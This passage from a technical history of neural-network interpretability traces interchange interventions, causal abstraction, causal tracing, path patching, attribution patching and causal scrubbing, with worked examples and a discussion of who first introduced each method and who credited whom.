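
where H and N are the outputs of the high-level model and the network. They proved that if this holds for all pairs, a high-level model with one intermediate variable is a constructive abstraction of the network.

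Trained networks rarely pass on every pair, so researchers need a measure of partial success. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of the tested swaps for which the network and the high-level model give the same output:

IIA = (number of swaps with matching outputs) / (number of swaps tested).

Geiger and colleagues credit interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), which Geiger and seven co-authors presented at a conference in 2022. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA becomes ordinary accuracy. The Stanford AI Lab points out that a network can have perfect ordinary accuracy and still score badly on IIA, because it may compute the right answers in a different way from the causal model.

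A high score can also mislead. Suppose the inputs of the OR network are independent whole numbers from 0 to 9, all equally likely, and the network works exactly as the hypothesis says. A researcher who aligns the high-level variable A with node A finds an IIA of 100%. Another researcher aligns it with node C by mistake. Swapping C never changes the network's output, but the high-level model usually predicts no change either. In 60% of bases the second input exceeds 3, so the output is true whatever the first test says. In the other 40%, base and source give the same result on the first test 52% of the time. The mistaken alignment therefore scores

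0.6 + 0.4 × 0.52 = 0.808, or about 81%.

If both researchers count only the pairs for which the high-level model predicts a change, node A still scores 100% and node C scores 0%. So an IIA figure means little until we know how many of the swaps should have changed the output.

### Negation in BERT, 2020

Geiger and colleagues first ran interchange interventions in 2020, to learn how BERT handles negation in natural language inference. In this task, a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. Negation reverses entailment: "dance" entails "move", but "not move" entails "not dance".

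"Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation" (2020) introduced a dataset of 2,678 sentence pairs that differ in a single noun, with one noun more general than the other. In 1,202 of the pairs, the noun is in the scope of "not". A BERT model trained on a standard inference dataset correctly classified 94.4% of the pairs without negation but only 2.2% of those with it. It had evidently learned which nouns were more general but ignored "not". After further training on some of the negated pairs, it correctly classified 90.0% of negated pairs whose nouns it had not seen under negation.

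A short algorithm solves the whole dataset. It stores the relation between the two nouns in a variable, *lexrel*, reverses this relation if the sentences contain "not", and returns the result. The experiment tested whether the retrained BERT also stores the noun relation somewhere and uses it in this way. Suppose the base sentences contain "not" and the noun changes from "trees" in the first to "elms" in the second, so the correct answer is entailment. In the source, the noun changes from "pugs" to "dogs", which is the opposite relation. If a vector stores *lexrel*, copying that vector from the source into the base should change the base's answer to neutral, which here means no entailment.

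Geiger and colleagues considered 36 places, 12 layers at each of three tokens. Probes could recover *lexrel* almost everywhere, so they did little to narrow the search. The researchers tried swaps at all 36 places and chose the most promising one, in the third layer at the noun of the second sentence. They then ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of examples.

The algorithm did not predict BERT's behaviour over the whole dataset, so they searched for subsets within which every swap gave the predicted output. They found four, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. They calculated that if swaps had random effects, the expected number of such subsets with more than 20 examples would be below one hundred-millionth. That rules out chance, but a trained network's behaviour is unlikely to be random anyway. The largest subset holds less than 4% of the dataset and only 13 of the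 dataset's 69 more specific nouns. But their search was greedy, adding examples one at a time, and covered only one location, so larger subsets may exist. Their conclusion that BERT "partially" embeds the algorithm is about as strong as these results allow. They acknowledged that the method still lacked a formal grounding.

### Quantifiers in BERT, 2021

Geiger and colleagues supplied that grounding the next year with constructive abstraction, and applied the method to a harder inference task. The task's sentences combine quantifiers, negation, adjectives and adverbs. For example, the premise "every baker eats no bread" contradicts the hypothesis "no angry baker eats no bread". A tree-shaped rule generated the labels, so the researchers already had a high-level model. The rule determines the relation between matching words, such as "baker" and "baker", then between matching phrases, and finally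 between the whole sentences.

They trained two networks on 500,000 examples and tested them on 10,000, using a split designed to prevent the networks from succeeding by memorisation. BERT reached 88.5%, and an LSTM, an older, recurrent kind of network, reached 46.3%. The best previous result was 80.2%, from a network with the tree built into its architecture. The natural explanation was that BERT had learned something like the tree.

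For each intermediate node in the tree, Geiger and colleagues reduced the high-level model to the inputs, that node and the output, and looked for a matching vector in BERT. They sampled 1,000 examples that the network classified correctly and ran the swap for all 1,000,000 ordered pairs at each candidate location. Testing 14 nodes across 11 layers took 154 sets of experiments, which averaged 1.15 hours each.

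To score a location, they linked two examples if swaps between them gave the predicted output in both directions, then looked for the largest group in which every example was linked to every other. Within such a group, the high-level model is an exact abstraction of the network. IIA is more lenient because it averages over successes and failures. To exclude locations that have no effect, they required at least one pair in the group for which the swap should change the answer. This would catch the mistake with node C in the OR network. But one such pair was enough, so a large group could still consist mostly of pairs for which the swap was predicted to change nothing.

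For almost every node, they found a sizeable group for BERT and a much smaller one for the LSTM. They looked most closely at the relation between the two object noun phrases, for which the best match was in BERT's fourth layer, at the adjective of the premise. Probes detected this relation at nearly every location they tried, but swaps showed that only a few locations held it in a form that affected the answer.

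A small network that adds three numbers illustrates the difference between probes and swaps. One hidden unit computes the sum of the first two inputs, another copies the third, and another adds up all three. Only this last unit feeds the output. A probe on the first unit recovers the partial sum perfectly, but swapping that unit's value doesn't change the output, which shows that the network doesn't use the unit to compute its answer.

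Attribution methods, which score how much each unit contributes to an output, avoid that mistake but can give the same score to units that hold different information. Suppose a network adds 3, 4, 5 and 2, and one unit holds 3 + 4 while another holds 5 + 2. Integrated gradients, a common attribution method, gives both units a score of 7. Swaps can distinguish them. If the source input differs only in the first number, swapping in its value for the first unit changes the output, while doing the same for the second unit does not.

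The BERT experiment supports only limited conclusions because its training data included labels for the intermediate phrases as well as for whole sentences. The researchers had in effect taught the networks the values they later searched for. Without those labels, BERT's test score fell to 54.5%. The result is still informative, because the LSTM had the same labels and showed much less of the structure. But it is stronger evidence that the method can find an algorithm that training has encouraged than that networks develop such algorithms without such labels.

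The other limit is that each node was tested separately, on its own group of examples, so BERT could pass all 14 tests without following the complete tree on any single input. In *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation*, Geiger, Potts and Icard (2023) acknowledged that the theory had until then supported only high-level models with one intermediate variable. Their extension lets a researcher replace the values of several variables at once, each with a value from a different source input.

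By 2022 the method had spread beyond its first application. A 2021 paper by Li, Nye and Andreas, listed by the Stanford AI Lab, used it to look for representations of meaning in language models. The Stanford group had also begun to use swaps to train networks to have a chosen causal structure, as well as to test for one. In this method, called interchange intervention training, the high-level model supplies the correct answer for each swapped run, and training adjusts the weights until the network gives that answer.

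### Who first swapped activations between inputs

Researchers had altered the internal states of language models before 2020, but in different ways. The main candidate for an earlier swap is *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, by Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, first posted in October 2019. They studied a recurrent network that turns commands such as "jump opposite left" into sequences of actions. The network's encoder compresses the command into a vector of 100 numbers, and its decoder produces the actions from that vector.

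Soulos and colleagues trained a second network to approximate that vector as a sum of parts, one for each word and its role in the command. When they gave the decoder the approximation instead of the real vector, it still produced the right actions for 94.8% of commands. They then subtracted the part for "opposite" from the real vector, added the part for "around", and checked whether the decoder now produced the actions for "jump around left". It usually did, even after several replacements in a row.

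This is a causal intervention on a hidden vector, and the researchers compared the result with a specific prediction. But the numbers they added came from their fitted approximation, not from an activation copied from a run of the network on "jump around left". Vig and colleagues copied activations but made no such prediction. The 2020 paper on negation has both copied activations and a specific prediction.

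Geiger and colleagues at Stanford later made the same distinction. They put the work of Soulos and colleagues among interventions that use a fitted representation, and their own work and that of Vig and colleagues among those that use values from another actual input. *Causal Abstraction* keeps the distinction and lists the Soulos paper under activation steering, which means pushing a network's activations in a chosen direction. The Stanford researchers have a stake in this distinction, but the published procedures support it.

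The two remaining papers, by Vig and colleagues and by Geiger and colleagues, both appeared in April 2020. Geiger and colleagues cite the other paper and summarise its findings, so they knew of it before they finished their own. This doesn't show which group ran its first swap earlier, because authors can add a citation at any revision. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues named Vig and colleagues, along with Elazar and colleagues, as the others who had built a general method on internal interventions.

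The 2023 article also lists a 2019 paper by Geiger and others among those that copy values from another input. But it describes the 2020 study as the first use of interchange interventions, and the group's other papers cite the 2019 paper for its dataset.

Among these works on language models, the earliest documented copying of activations between inputs dates from April 2020, when two academic groups reported it. The first example in any kind of neural network could be different, because Bau and colleagues in 2019 and Besserve and colleagues in 2020 intervened on clusters of neurons in image generators.

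## How activation patching reached alignment research, 2022 to early 2023

The two academic groups that copied activations between inputs in 2020 did not call this activation patching. Alignment researchers adopted the method and the name in 2022 and early 2023, through two papers and a series of online guides. At each step they recorded where they thought the method came from, so we can check the charge that people on alignment forums reinvented it.

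### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) set out to find where a language model stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Researchers usually call it the ROME paper, after Rank-One Model Editing, the technique it introduced. The four researchers were academics at MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion in Israel. One of them, Yonatan Belinkov, had also worked on the gender-bias paper of 2020 and the agreement paper of 2021. The project was also linked to alignment through an Open Philanthropy grant for AI alignment that three of the four shared.

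Their method, causal tracing, takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers store the residual stream at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, and the model usually loses the answer.
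3. In the restoration run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back the clean state at one token and one layer. Everything after that point recomputes.

They repeat the third run for each token and layer. With P for the probability of the right answer, the two quantities are

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(corrupted, with one state restored) − P(corrupted).

If the corrupted input corresponds to the untreated patient and the clean input to the treated one, the second line is the natural indirect effect.

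Meng and colleagues ran this on 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15 of 48, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the total. This early site was the new finding. States in the final layers at the last token of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model's prediction is computed from them.

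They restored the outputs of the MLP layers and the attention layers separately to compare their effects. Restoring one layer's output did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. On the last subject token, the MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention layers only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

They also tested whether a restored state acts through later MLP layers by restoring the clean state while holding the MLP layers at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states higher up kept most of theirs. They inferred that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve information about the subject stored in the model, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

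As a further test, they rewrote the weights of one MLP layer so that the model would, for example, say the Space Needle is in Paris. The edits carried over best to rephrased prompts when they targeted the last subject token at around layer 18, close to the layers identified by causal tracing. This agreement is encouraging but doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact there, since an edit could also work by overriding a fact stored elsewhere.

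Some cases differed from the average. When the model recalled who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". The noise also had to be large, because at one standard deviation instead of three, the total effect was so small that the researchers could hardly tell which states mattered. Other kinds of strong noise gave similar maps, as did models of up to 20 billion parameters.

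Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing as causal mediation analysis, cited Pearl for the definition of indirect effects, and credited Vig and colleagues with showing that the framework suits language models. They also described their experiment with frozen MLP layers as probing Pearl's path-specific effects. Their main change was to create the second input by adding noise, whereas Vig and colleagues had swapped a word.

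They claim more in one sentence of their related-work section, where they write that causal tracing "introduces paired interventions" for measuring the indirect effects of individual hidden states. Vig and colleagues had already measured indirect effects by combining two runs, though for neurons and attention heads. The closest precedent for searching a grid of layers and tokens was the 2020 study of negation, which the ROME paper doesn't cite. In that study, Geiger, Richardson and Potts swapped whole vectors at 36 places in BERT.

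### Path patching and the indirect object circuit

In November 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used activation patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to try to explain how GPT-2 small finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". All five authors were at Redwood Research, an alignment organisation, and one of them, Jacob Steinhardt, was also at Berkeley. Redwood later named this project as the inspiration for causal scrubbing.

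The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A short algorithm finds it by listing the names in the sentence, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as likely as "John". The model gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

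For the second input, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones. These "ABC" sentences keep the grammar but have no repeated name, so they lack the information that the task needs. Patching a head's output from an ABC sentence into the original shows whether the head matters. It doesn't show whether the head acts on the output directly or by way of other heads. Path patching separates these routes by choosing a sender, which is one attention head, and one or more receivers, which are inputs to later heads or the final residual stream:

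1. Run the original sentence and the ABC sentence, and store the activations from both.
2. Run the original again with the sender's output taken from the ABC sentence. Hold every other attention head at its original output, let the MLP layers recompute, and record the values that the receivers would now take.
3. Run the original a last time, set the receivers to the recorded values, and let everything after them recompute.
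4. Compare the logit difference with that of the untouched model.

Step 2 freezes the other heads, so the sender can't influence a receiver through any of them. The result is the effect of the chosen connection alone, averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

Wang and colleagues used this to work backwards from the output. They first took the final residual stream as the receiver and found three heads in layers 9 and 10 whose replacement sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy what they attend to, so the researchers called them name movers. Two other heads lowered the correct name's logit. The next receivers were the name movers' queries, which help determine where those heads attend. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 were found to steer the name movers away from "John". Another round of patching led to heads in earlier layers that detect the repeated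 name.

The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. The researchers tested it by replacing the output of every other head with its average over ABC sentences. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. That result is less impressive given that a simpler circuit, which left out several groups of heads, came even closer to the full model (a gap of 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit).

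They therefore added a harder test, completeness. If a circuit includes everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should damage both equally. The circuit passed when they removed heads at random or one group at a time. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, almost as much as the intact model's logit difference. The simpler circuit did about as badly in that search, and worse on the easier removals.

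One reason for the difficulty is that some heads in GPT-2 small take over when others are knocked out. When the researchers knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They called the heads that compensated backup name movers and included eight of them in the circuit. An experiment that patches only one head at a time can easily miss such heads.

The circuit did lead to a correct prediction about the model's behaviour. If the model works by detecting repeated names, a sentence that also repeats "Mary" should confuse it. With an added sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the model preferred the wrong name 0.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

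The Redwood team wrote, fairly, that path patching "generalizes" the mediation analysis of Vig and colleagues, who had named path-specific effects as a next step. But Pearl had defined such effects for any set of paths in 2001, and Meng and colleagues had cut one kind of path earlier in 2022. The Redwood team added a procedure for single connections between heads, which they repeated until they had a whole circuit.

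Their paper also uses the name "activation patching", for the plainer experiment in which a head's new output affects everything downstream. With it they asked what the four heads in layers 7 and 8 tell the name movers. They built sentences that reversed or scrambled either the position of the first "John" or the identity of the repeated name, and patched the four heads' outputs from these sentences. The logit difference was close to

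2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal,

where each signal is 1 if intact and −1 if reversed, and a scrambled name counts as 0. Reversing the position alone should therefore give −1.32, and the measured value was −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". The heads mostly pass on where the repeated name stood, and to a lesser extent which name it was.

### Nanda's guides and the name

Neel Nanda did much to spread the name "activation patching". He had worked with Chris Olah at Anthropic, and by February 2023, when Filan (2023) interviewed him for a podcast, he was doing independent research and producing resources to build the field. The largest of these, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, came out in December 2022. Nanda wanted it to be a "canonical source" for the field's concepts and suggested that newcomers read it from top to bottom. He also published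 a tutorial notebook that used activation patching to recover much of the indirect object circuit, and a software library, TransformerLens, that made such experiments easy to run.

Newcomers had few alternatives. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review by Bereska and Gavves, still described the most accessible introductions as scattered across blogs and lists, and three of the seven it cites are by Nanda.

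A mistake about origins in these guides could therefore spread widely, and the 2022 guide contained one. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that it credited activation patching to the ROME paper. It also classed the technique, but not the ROME paper, as mechanistic interpretability. In a footnote, Saphra and Wiegreffe corrected the credit, noting that Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had first applied the technique to neural networks, both in 2020.

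By then Nanda had already made half of this correction himself. *Attribution Patching*, his early 2023 write-up of a project from his time at Anthropic, names the gender-bias study as the earliest work of this kind he had seen and says that Pearl's work on causal inference heavily inspired it. It doesn't mention Geiger. Nanda writes that he first met activation patching as causal tracing in the ROME paper and isn't sure where either name came from. Wang and colleagues had used "activation patching" a month before the glossary appeared, so Nanda probably popularised the name without coining it. But they thank him for feedback on their paper, so either may have got the phrase from the other.

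The project itself dealt with cost. Activation patching needs a separate run for every activation tested. Nanda proposed estimating all the effects at once from the slope (gradient) of the output with respect to each activation:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × slope in the corrupted run.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the change in each number in an activation by the slope of the output with respect to that number, then adding up the products. This takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which is how training calculates slopes. For GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens, patching each of 1,200 heads at each token takes 120,000 runs, and Nanda estimated that attribution patching cuts the computation by a factor of about 30,000. On the indirect object task, the estimates were good for individual heads but poor for the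 residual stream, where a patch changes too much at once for a straight-line estimate.

He also suspected that the ROME paper needed its windows of ten layers because it measured probabilities. If the corrupted run gives the right answer a probability of 1% and the clean run gives it 50%, a patch that recovers half of the difference in log probability raises the probability to only about 7%, which is 12% of the way from 1% to 50%. A single layer with a large effect on log probability could therefore look almost irrelevant.

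### The direction of the patch

Nanda uses "activation patching" for copying in either direction, "causal tracing" for copying from the clean run into the corrupted one, and "resample ablation" for the reverse. The two directions can give different effect sizes. In the earlier network with Y = A + B + 2AB, copying A from the clean run (*x* = 1) into the corrupted run (*x* = 0) raises the output by 1, the natural indirect effect, while copying it the other way lowers the output by 3. A researcher would therefore attribute a quarter of the total effect of 4 to A after restoring it, but three quarters after removing it. Meng and colleagues restored clean states, whereas Wang and colleagues put ABC activations into a clean run, so their effect sizes wouldn't be comparable even if they had studied the same task.

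In Nanda's account, restoring finds activations that are sufficient for a behaviour, and removing finds those that are necessary. If the output needs both A and B, restoring A alone has no effect, but removing it destroys the behaviour. If either one is enough, restoring A brings the behaviour back, but removing it has no effect. The backup name movers are a real example of the second case, since the model could do without the name movers even though it normally relied on them.

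Attribution patching gives the exact effect of patching A in both directions. The slope of Y with respect to A is 1 + 2B, which is 1 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run, so the estimates are +1 and −3. But the corrupted-run estimates for A and B add up to 2, while patching both units together raises the output by 4. The sum misses the interaction between A and B because each estimate covers a change to only one activation.

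### Who cited whom

The table covers the January 2023 version of the ROME paper, the first version of the Redwood paper, and Nanda's post.

| Work | Pearl | Vig and colleagues | Geiger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Cited for causal graphs, indirect effects and path-specific effects | Cited for bringing mediation analysis to language models | Not cited |
| Wang and colleagues | Not cited | Cited for the analysis that path patching generalises, and as an example of finding model errors | 2021 paper cited once, in a list of work on mechanistic interpretability |
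| Nanda, *Attribution Patching* | Named as the inspiration for Vig and colleagues | Named as the earliest such work he had seen | Not mentioned |

The record points to influence from earlier work more than to independent invention. The ROME paper shares an author with the gender-bias study and presents its method as an application of the same framework. The Redwood team cited both papers. Nanda worked on attribution patching in February and March 2022, just as the ROME paper appeared, and says that the paper heavily inspired him. Copying activations is a simple operation, so someone at Redwood or Anthropic may still have thought of it before reading the earlier work, but no such claim appears in the three works.

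The 2022 glossary is an example of another of the four relations, in which a method is reused but its original source is no longer cited. Nanda learned the technique from the ROME paper and credited that paper, which itself referred to Vig and colleagues and to Pearl. The Redwood paper is a milder case, since it is linked to Pearl only through Vig and colleagues. The vocabulary also changed. In a later lecture, Geiger lists the ROME paper among those that explicitly use mediation, but groups the Redwood paper with the work on circuits.

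Path patching, attribution patching and causal tracing are new methods built from an old operation, though causal tracing changes it less than the other two. Nothing in these works shows that anyone knowingly omitted a direct precedent.

In these works, forum researchers borrowed activation patching from academics rather than reinventing it. They mostly acknowledged this, though for a time they credited the wrong paper. The complaints about reinvention that Saphra and Wiegreffe collected from social media mostly concern other topics, such as probes and the study of word meaning through vectors, and may well be fair there.

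Causal abstraction received less credit. None of the three works credits Geiger and colleagues with copying activations between inputs. Forum culture alone can't explain this, because the ROME paper is the most academic of the three. The 2020 negation study had appeared at BlackboxNLP, a workshop Belinkov helped found. He may have known of it and thought it too distant to cite, or he may have missed it. Only the Redwood paper cites any of the Stanford group's work, so at least one of its five authors knew of the 2021 paper on causal abstraction by November 2022.

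## Causal scrubbing and its missing citation, December 2022 to February 2023

Wang and colleagues had to devise their own tests of whether their circuit explained GPT-2's behaviour, and the circuit did well on some and badly on others. On 3 December 2022, a month after their paper, eight researchers at the same organisation, Redwood Research, published a general test called causal scrubbing. They objected that people in the field judged explanations by whatever evidence was available. Meng and colleagues had checked where GPT-2 stores facts by editing one, and a paper from Anthropic on induction heads had offered six separate lines of evidence. Readers needed to understand both the explanation and the behaviour in depth to weigh such evidence. The Redwood team wanted a method more like property-based testing in software, where a program generates test cases automatically from a stated rule.

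Their method, causal scrubbing, tests a precise hypothesis about how a network does something by making every activation replacement that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis passes if the network performs as well as before.

### Two graphs and a map between them

The researcher first chooses a dataset and a quantity to explain. This is usually the model's average loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the right answers, so lower is better. The hypothesis itself has three parts, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* writes as (G, I, c):

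- G is a computational graph of the network, including the step that calculates the loss. The researcher may redraw it in any way that leaves its output unchanged on every input in the dataset.
- I is the interpretation, a smaller graph whose nodes compute things a person can understand, such as whether the first number in the input exceeds 3.
- c is the correspondence, which assigns each node of I to a different node of G. If two nodes are connected in I, their counterparts in G must be connected too.

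Any node of G without a counterpart in I is unimportant according to the hypothesis.

The correspondence doesn't specify how values in one graph translate into values in the other. A researcher who matches a node to "exceeds 3" doesn't have to know which activations mean yes and which mean no. Causal scrubbing tests the weaker claim that the network's activations on two inputs are interchangeable if the interpretation's node has the same value on both. It can't distinguish a node that represents "the number is even" from one that represents "the number is odd", since both sort the inputs into the same two groups.

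A hypothesis permits replacing an important activation with its value on any other input for which the matching node of I has the same value, and replacing an unimportant activation with its value on any input.

The third number in an input might matter to one part of a network but not to another, in which case we would want to replace it only along the path where it doesn't matter. The Redwood team therefore describe the procedure on a treeified graph, in which each path from input to output has its own copy of the nodes and the input. Replacing an activation is then the same as replacing all the copies of the input that lead to it.

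The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset and start at the output node.
2. Look at each node that feeds the current one. If the node is important, draw a new input at random from those on which its counterpart in I has the same value as on the reference. This new input becomes the reference for that branch.
3. If the node is unimportant, take its activation from an input drawn at random from the whole dataset. All the unimportant nodes that feed the same node share one such input.
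4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 along every important branch until it reaches the input.
5. Compute forwards from the collected values to the output, and record the result.

The scrubbed expectation is the average of these results over many reference inputs. The researcher compares it with the same average for the untouched network.

In step 3, the unimportant nodes share an input because a researcher can draw an attention layer as one node or as a dozen separate heads, and this choice would change the result if each unimportant node had its own random input. The team also accepted other ways of sampling, as long as the researcher states which one the hypothesis implies.

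They wanted each run to include as many replacements as the hypothesis allows. In an appendix, they formalized this by proving that the procedure has the maximum entropy (is the most random) of all those that give every node of the interpretation its usual distribution of inputs. The drawback of this thoroughness is that the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

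### One scrub of the OR network

The team's example was the OR network from the section on causal abstraction, whose node D should output true if either of the first two numbers exceeds 3. Take the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), both with the correct label "true". The first number exceeds 3 in both, so under the hypothesis, we may swap A's activation between them. We may also swap D's, because "A or B" is true for both, but not B's, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 does not.

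A full scrub combines many such swaps. Suppose (5, 6, 7) is the reference and the random draws go as follows.

| Node | Reference for its branch | What the new input must match | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | (5, 6, 7) | "A or B" is true | (8, 0, 4) |
| A | (8, 0, 4) | First number exceeds 3 | (9, 1, 2) |
| B | (8, 0, 4) | Second number does not exceed 3 | (1, 2, 9) |
| C | – | Nothing | (2, 7, 5) |

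A depends only on the first number, so it keeps the 9 and takes the other two numbers from another random input, say (3, 5, 0). It computes on (9, 5, 0) and outputs true. B keeps the 2 and might compute on (6, 2, 3), which gives false. C computes on (2, 7, 5). D combines the three activations, and if the hypothesis is right, it outputs true, the same as the original input's label.

This process replaces all three original numbers. B was true on (5, 6, 7) and is now false. The scrub preserves only the fact that at least one of the two tests succeeds, because according to the hypothesis nothing else about the input affects whether the network gets the answer right.

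A faulty hypothesis shows up as a loss of performance. Suppose the inputs are again independent whole numbers from 0 to 9, all equally likely, and a researcher proposes that only A matters. The scrub then replaces B with its value from a random input, and accuracy falls from 100% to about 81%. The arithmetic is the same as for the mistaken alignment with node C.

That sounds like a decent score for a hypothesis that omits half of the mechanism. But most answers in this dataset are "true", so even if we shuffled the labels at random, the network's outputs would match them 73% of the time. The Redwood team therefore reported results on a scale from that kind of baseline to normal performance:

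performance recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − normal loss).

With accuracy in place of loss, the faulty hypothesis recovers (81 − 73) / (100 − 73), or about 29%.

### Why the replacement comes from another input

Researchers had more often removed a component by setting its output to zero or to its average over the dataset. Wang and colleagues used averages to test their circuit. The Redwood team argued that these methods test the wrong claim. People who call a component unimportant usually mean that its output carries no information relevant to the task, not that the network ignores the output altogether. If the network did ignore it, replacing the output with enormous numbers would change nothing, which is almost never true. Resampling ablation tests directly whether the output carries relevant information, by replacing it with the component's output on a randomly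 chosen input. The replacement has the usual range and variety but no connection with the original input.

The component may also never produce zero or its average, and networks respond unpredictably to such values. Suppose a model that estimates a quantity happens to give higher estimates whenever one irrelevant component is held at its average. This would improve performance on data where the model normally guesses too low and worsen it where the model guesses too high. The component would therefore look harmful in the first case and useful in the second.

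Another of the team's examples is a network trained with dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training. The network normally relies on modules M1 and M2, but it has learned to use M3 when M2 is off. If we set M2's output to zero, M3 takes over, performance barely falls, and we wrongly conclude that M2 does nothing. If we instead replace M2's output with its output from another input, the network uses the misleading information and performs worse, which shows that M2 matters.

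The team made a similar objection to causal tracing, that random noise takes a network away from its normal activations and may have no effect if the activations are much larger than the noise. The objection doesn't apply to the academic work of 2020 and 2021, because Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues also copied activations from other real inputs.

### Parentheses and induction

One of the team's two test cases was a small transformer trained to say whether a sequence of parentheses balances. They had studied this model before and thought they understood it. Their explanation had three parts:

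1. Three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the sequence has equally many opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one. The third checks that no closing parenthesis comes before its partner.
2. The first two heads read only from the first position, where a head in the earliest layer has recorded what proportion of the parentheses are open.
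3. The third head reads from every position and uses the depth of nesting there.

Redwood Research tested the first claim alone and then in combination with the others.

| Claims tested | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

The score falls as the hypothesis becomes more specific, because each added claim permits more replacements. A single run of the full hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 different inputs, 42 of them for the third head. The team concluded that their explanation was roughly right but had missed some pathways or misdescribed some features.

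Claim 2 needed extra work because causal scrubbing only allows swaps between inputs with exactly equal proportions, and a proportion can take many values. To get around this, the researchers wrote the early head's output as an estimate, calculated from the proportion, plus a remainder. They proposed that only the estimate mattered.

The second test case was induction in a language model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text and "Harry" appears again later, induction leads the model to predict "Potter" next. In the standard explanation, a head in the first layer records, at each position, which token came just before. An induction head in the second layer then attends to an earlier position whose preceding token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position.

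An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions to determine how much of each position's value to copy. In the simplest version of the hypothesis, the induction head's queries and values depend only on the token at their own position, and its keys depend only on the first layer's record of the previous token. When tested with causal scrubbing, this version recovered 35% of performance on web text where induction tends to help.

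The researchers then revised the hypothesis in three ways. They let the head match a run of three tokens instead of one, let the queries and values include some of the first layer's output for their own position, and separately treated three first-layer heads that attend to repeats of the current token. The revised hypothesis recovered 86%.

The 35% figure is more informative than the 86% figure because it shows that the textbook account of induction heads leaves out most of what makes them useful, even in a tiny model. The rise to 86% is harder to judge because each of the first two changes made the test easier by letting more information through. A hypothesis that everything matters would allow no replacements, so it would recover 100% without explaining anything.

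### How a wrong hypothesis can pass

The authors did not claim that the test catches every error. If two features always occur together in the dataset, the test can't show which one a component detects. It also can't test a claim when no two inputs share the required property. For example, very few web pages have the same first name in the same three places.

A hypothesis can also score well because it leaves something out. The indirect object circuit contains heads that work against the correct answer. If a researcher tests a hypothesis about the name movers that omits these heads, using sentences where the right answer is always a name, scrubbing replaces the omitted heads' outputs with irrelevant ones. Without their opposition, the name movers appear to explain more of the performance than they do.

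Separate sampling can also make a hypothesis look more accurate than it is. If two terms in a network each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, their sum has a variance of 3. If the scrub draws them from different inputs, the correlation disappears and the variance falls to 2. If the lost variation was harmful noise, the scrubbed network performs better than it should.

The team proposed handling such cases with an adversary, a second person or program that tries to add whatever detail to a hypothesis would change its score most. If the score changes a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important.

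In March 2023, *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, by researchers who had used Redwood's code, described more problems with the method. Because the method compares averages, a wrong hypothesis can pass if its replacements raise the loss on some inputs and lower it on others. The method also doesn't flag hypotheses that are too vague. Passing the test is therefore weaker evidence than failing it.

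### What the percentages mean

The scale itself was a problem. The scrubbed parenthesis model had a loss of 1.22, which counted as 72% recovered. About 26% of the sequences in the dataset were balanced, so a program that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of 0.573. It would score about 87% on the team's scale, well above the full hypothesis and almost level with claims 1 and 2.

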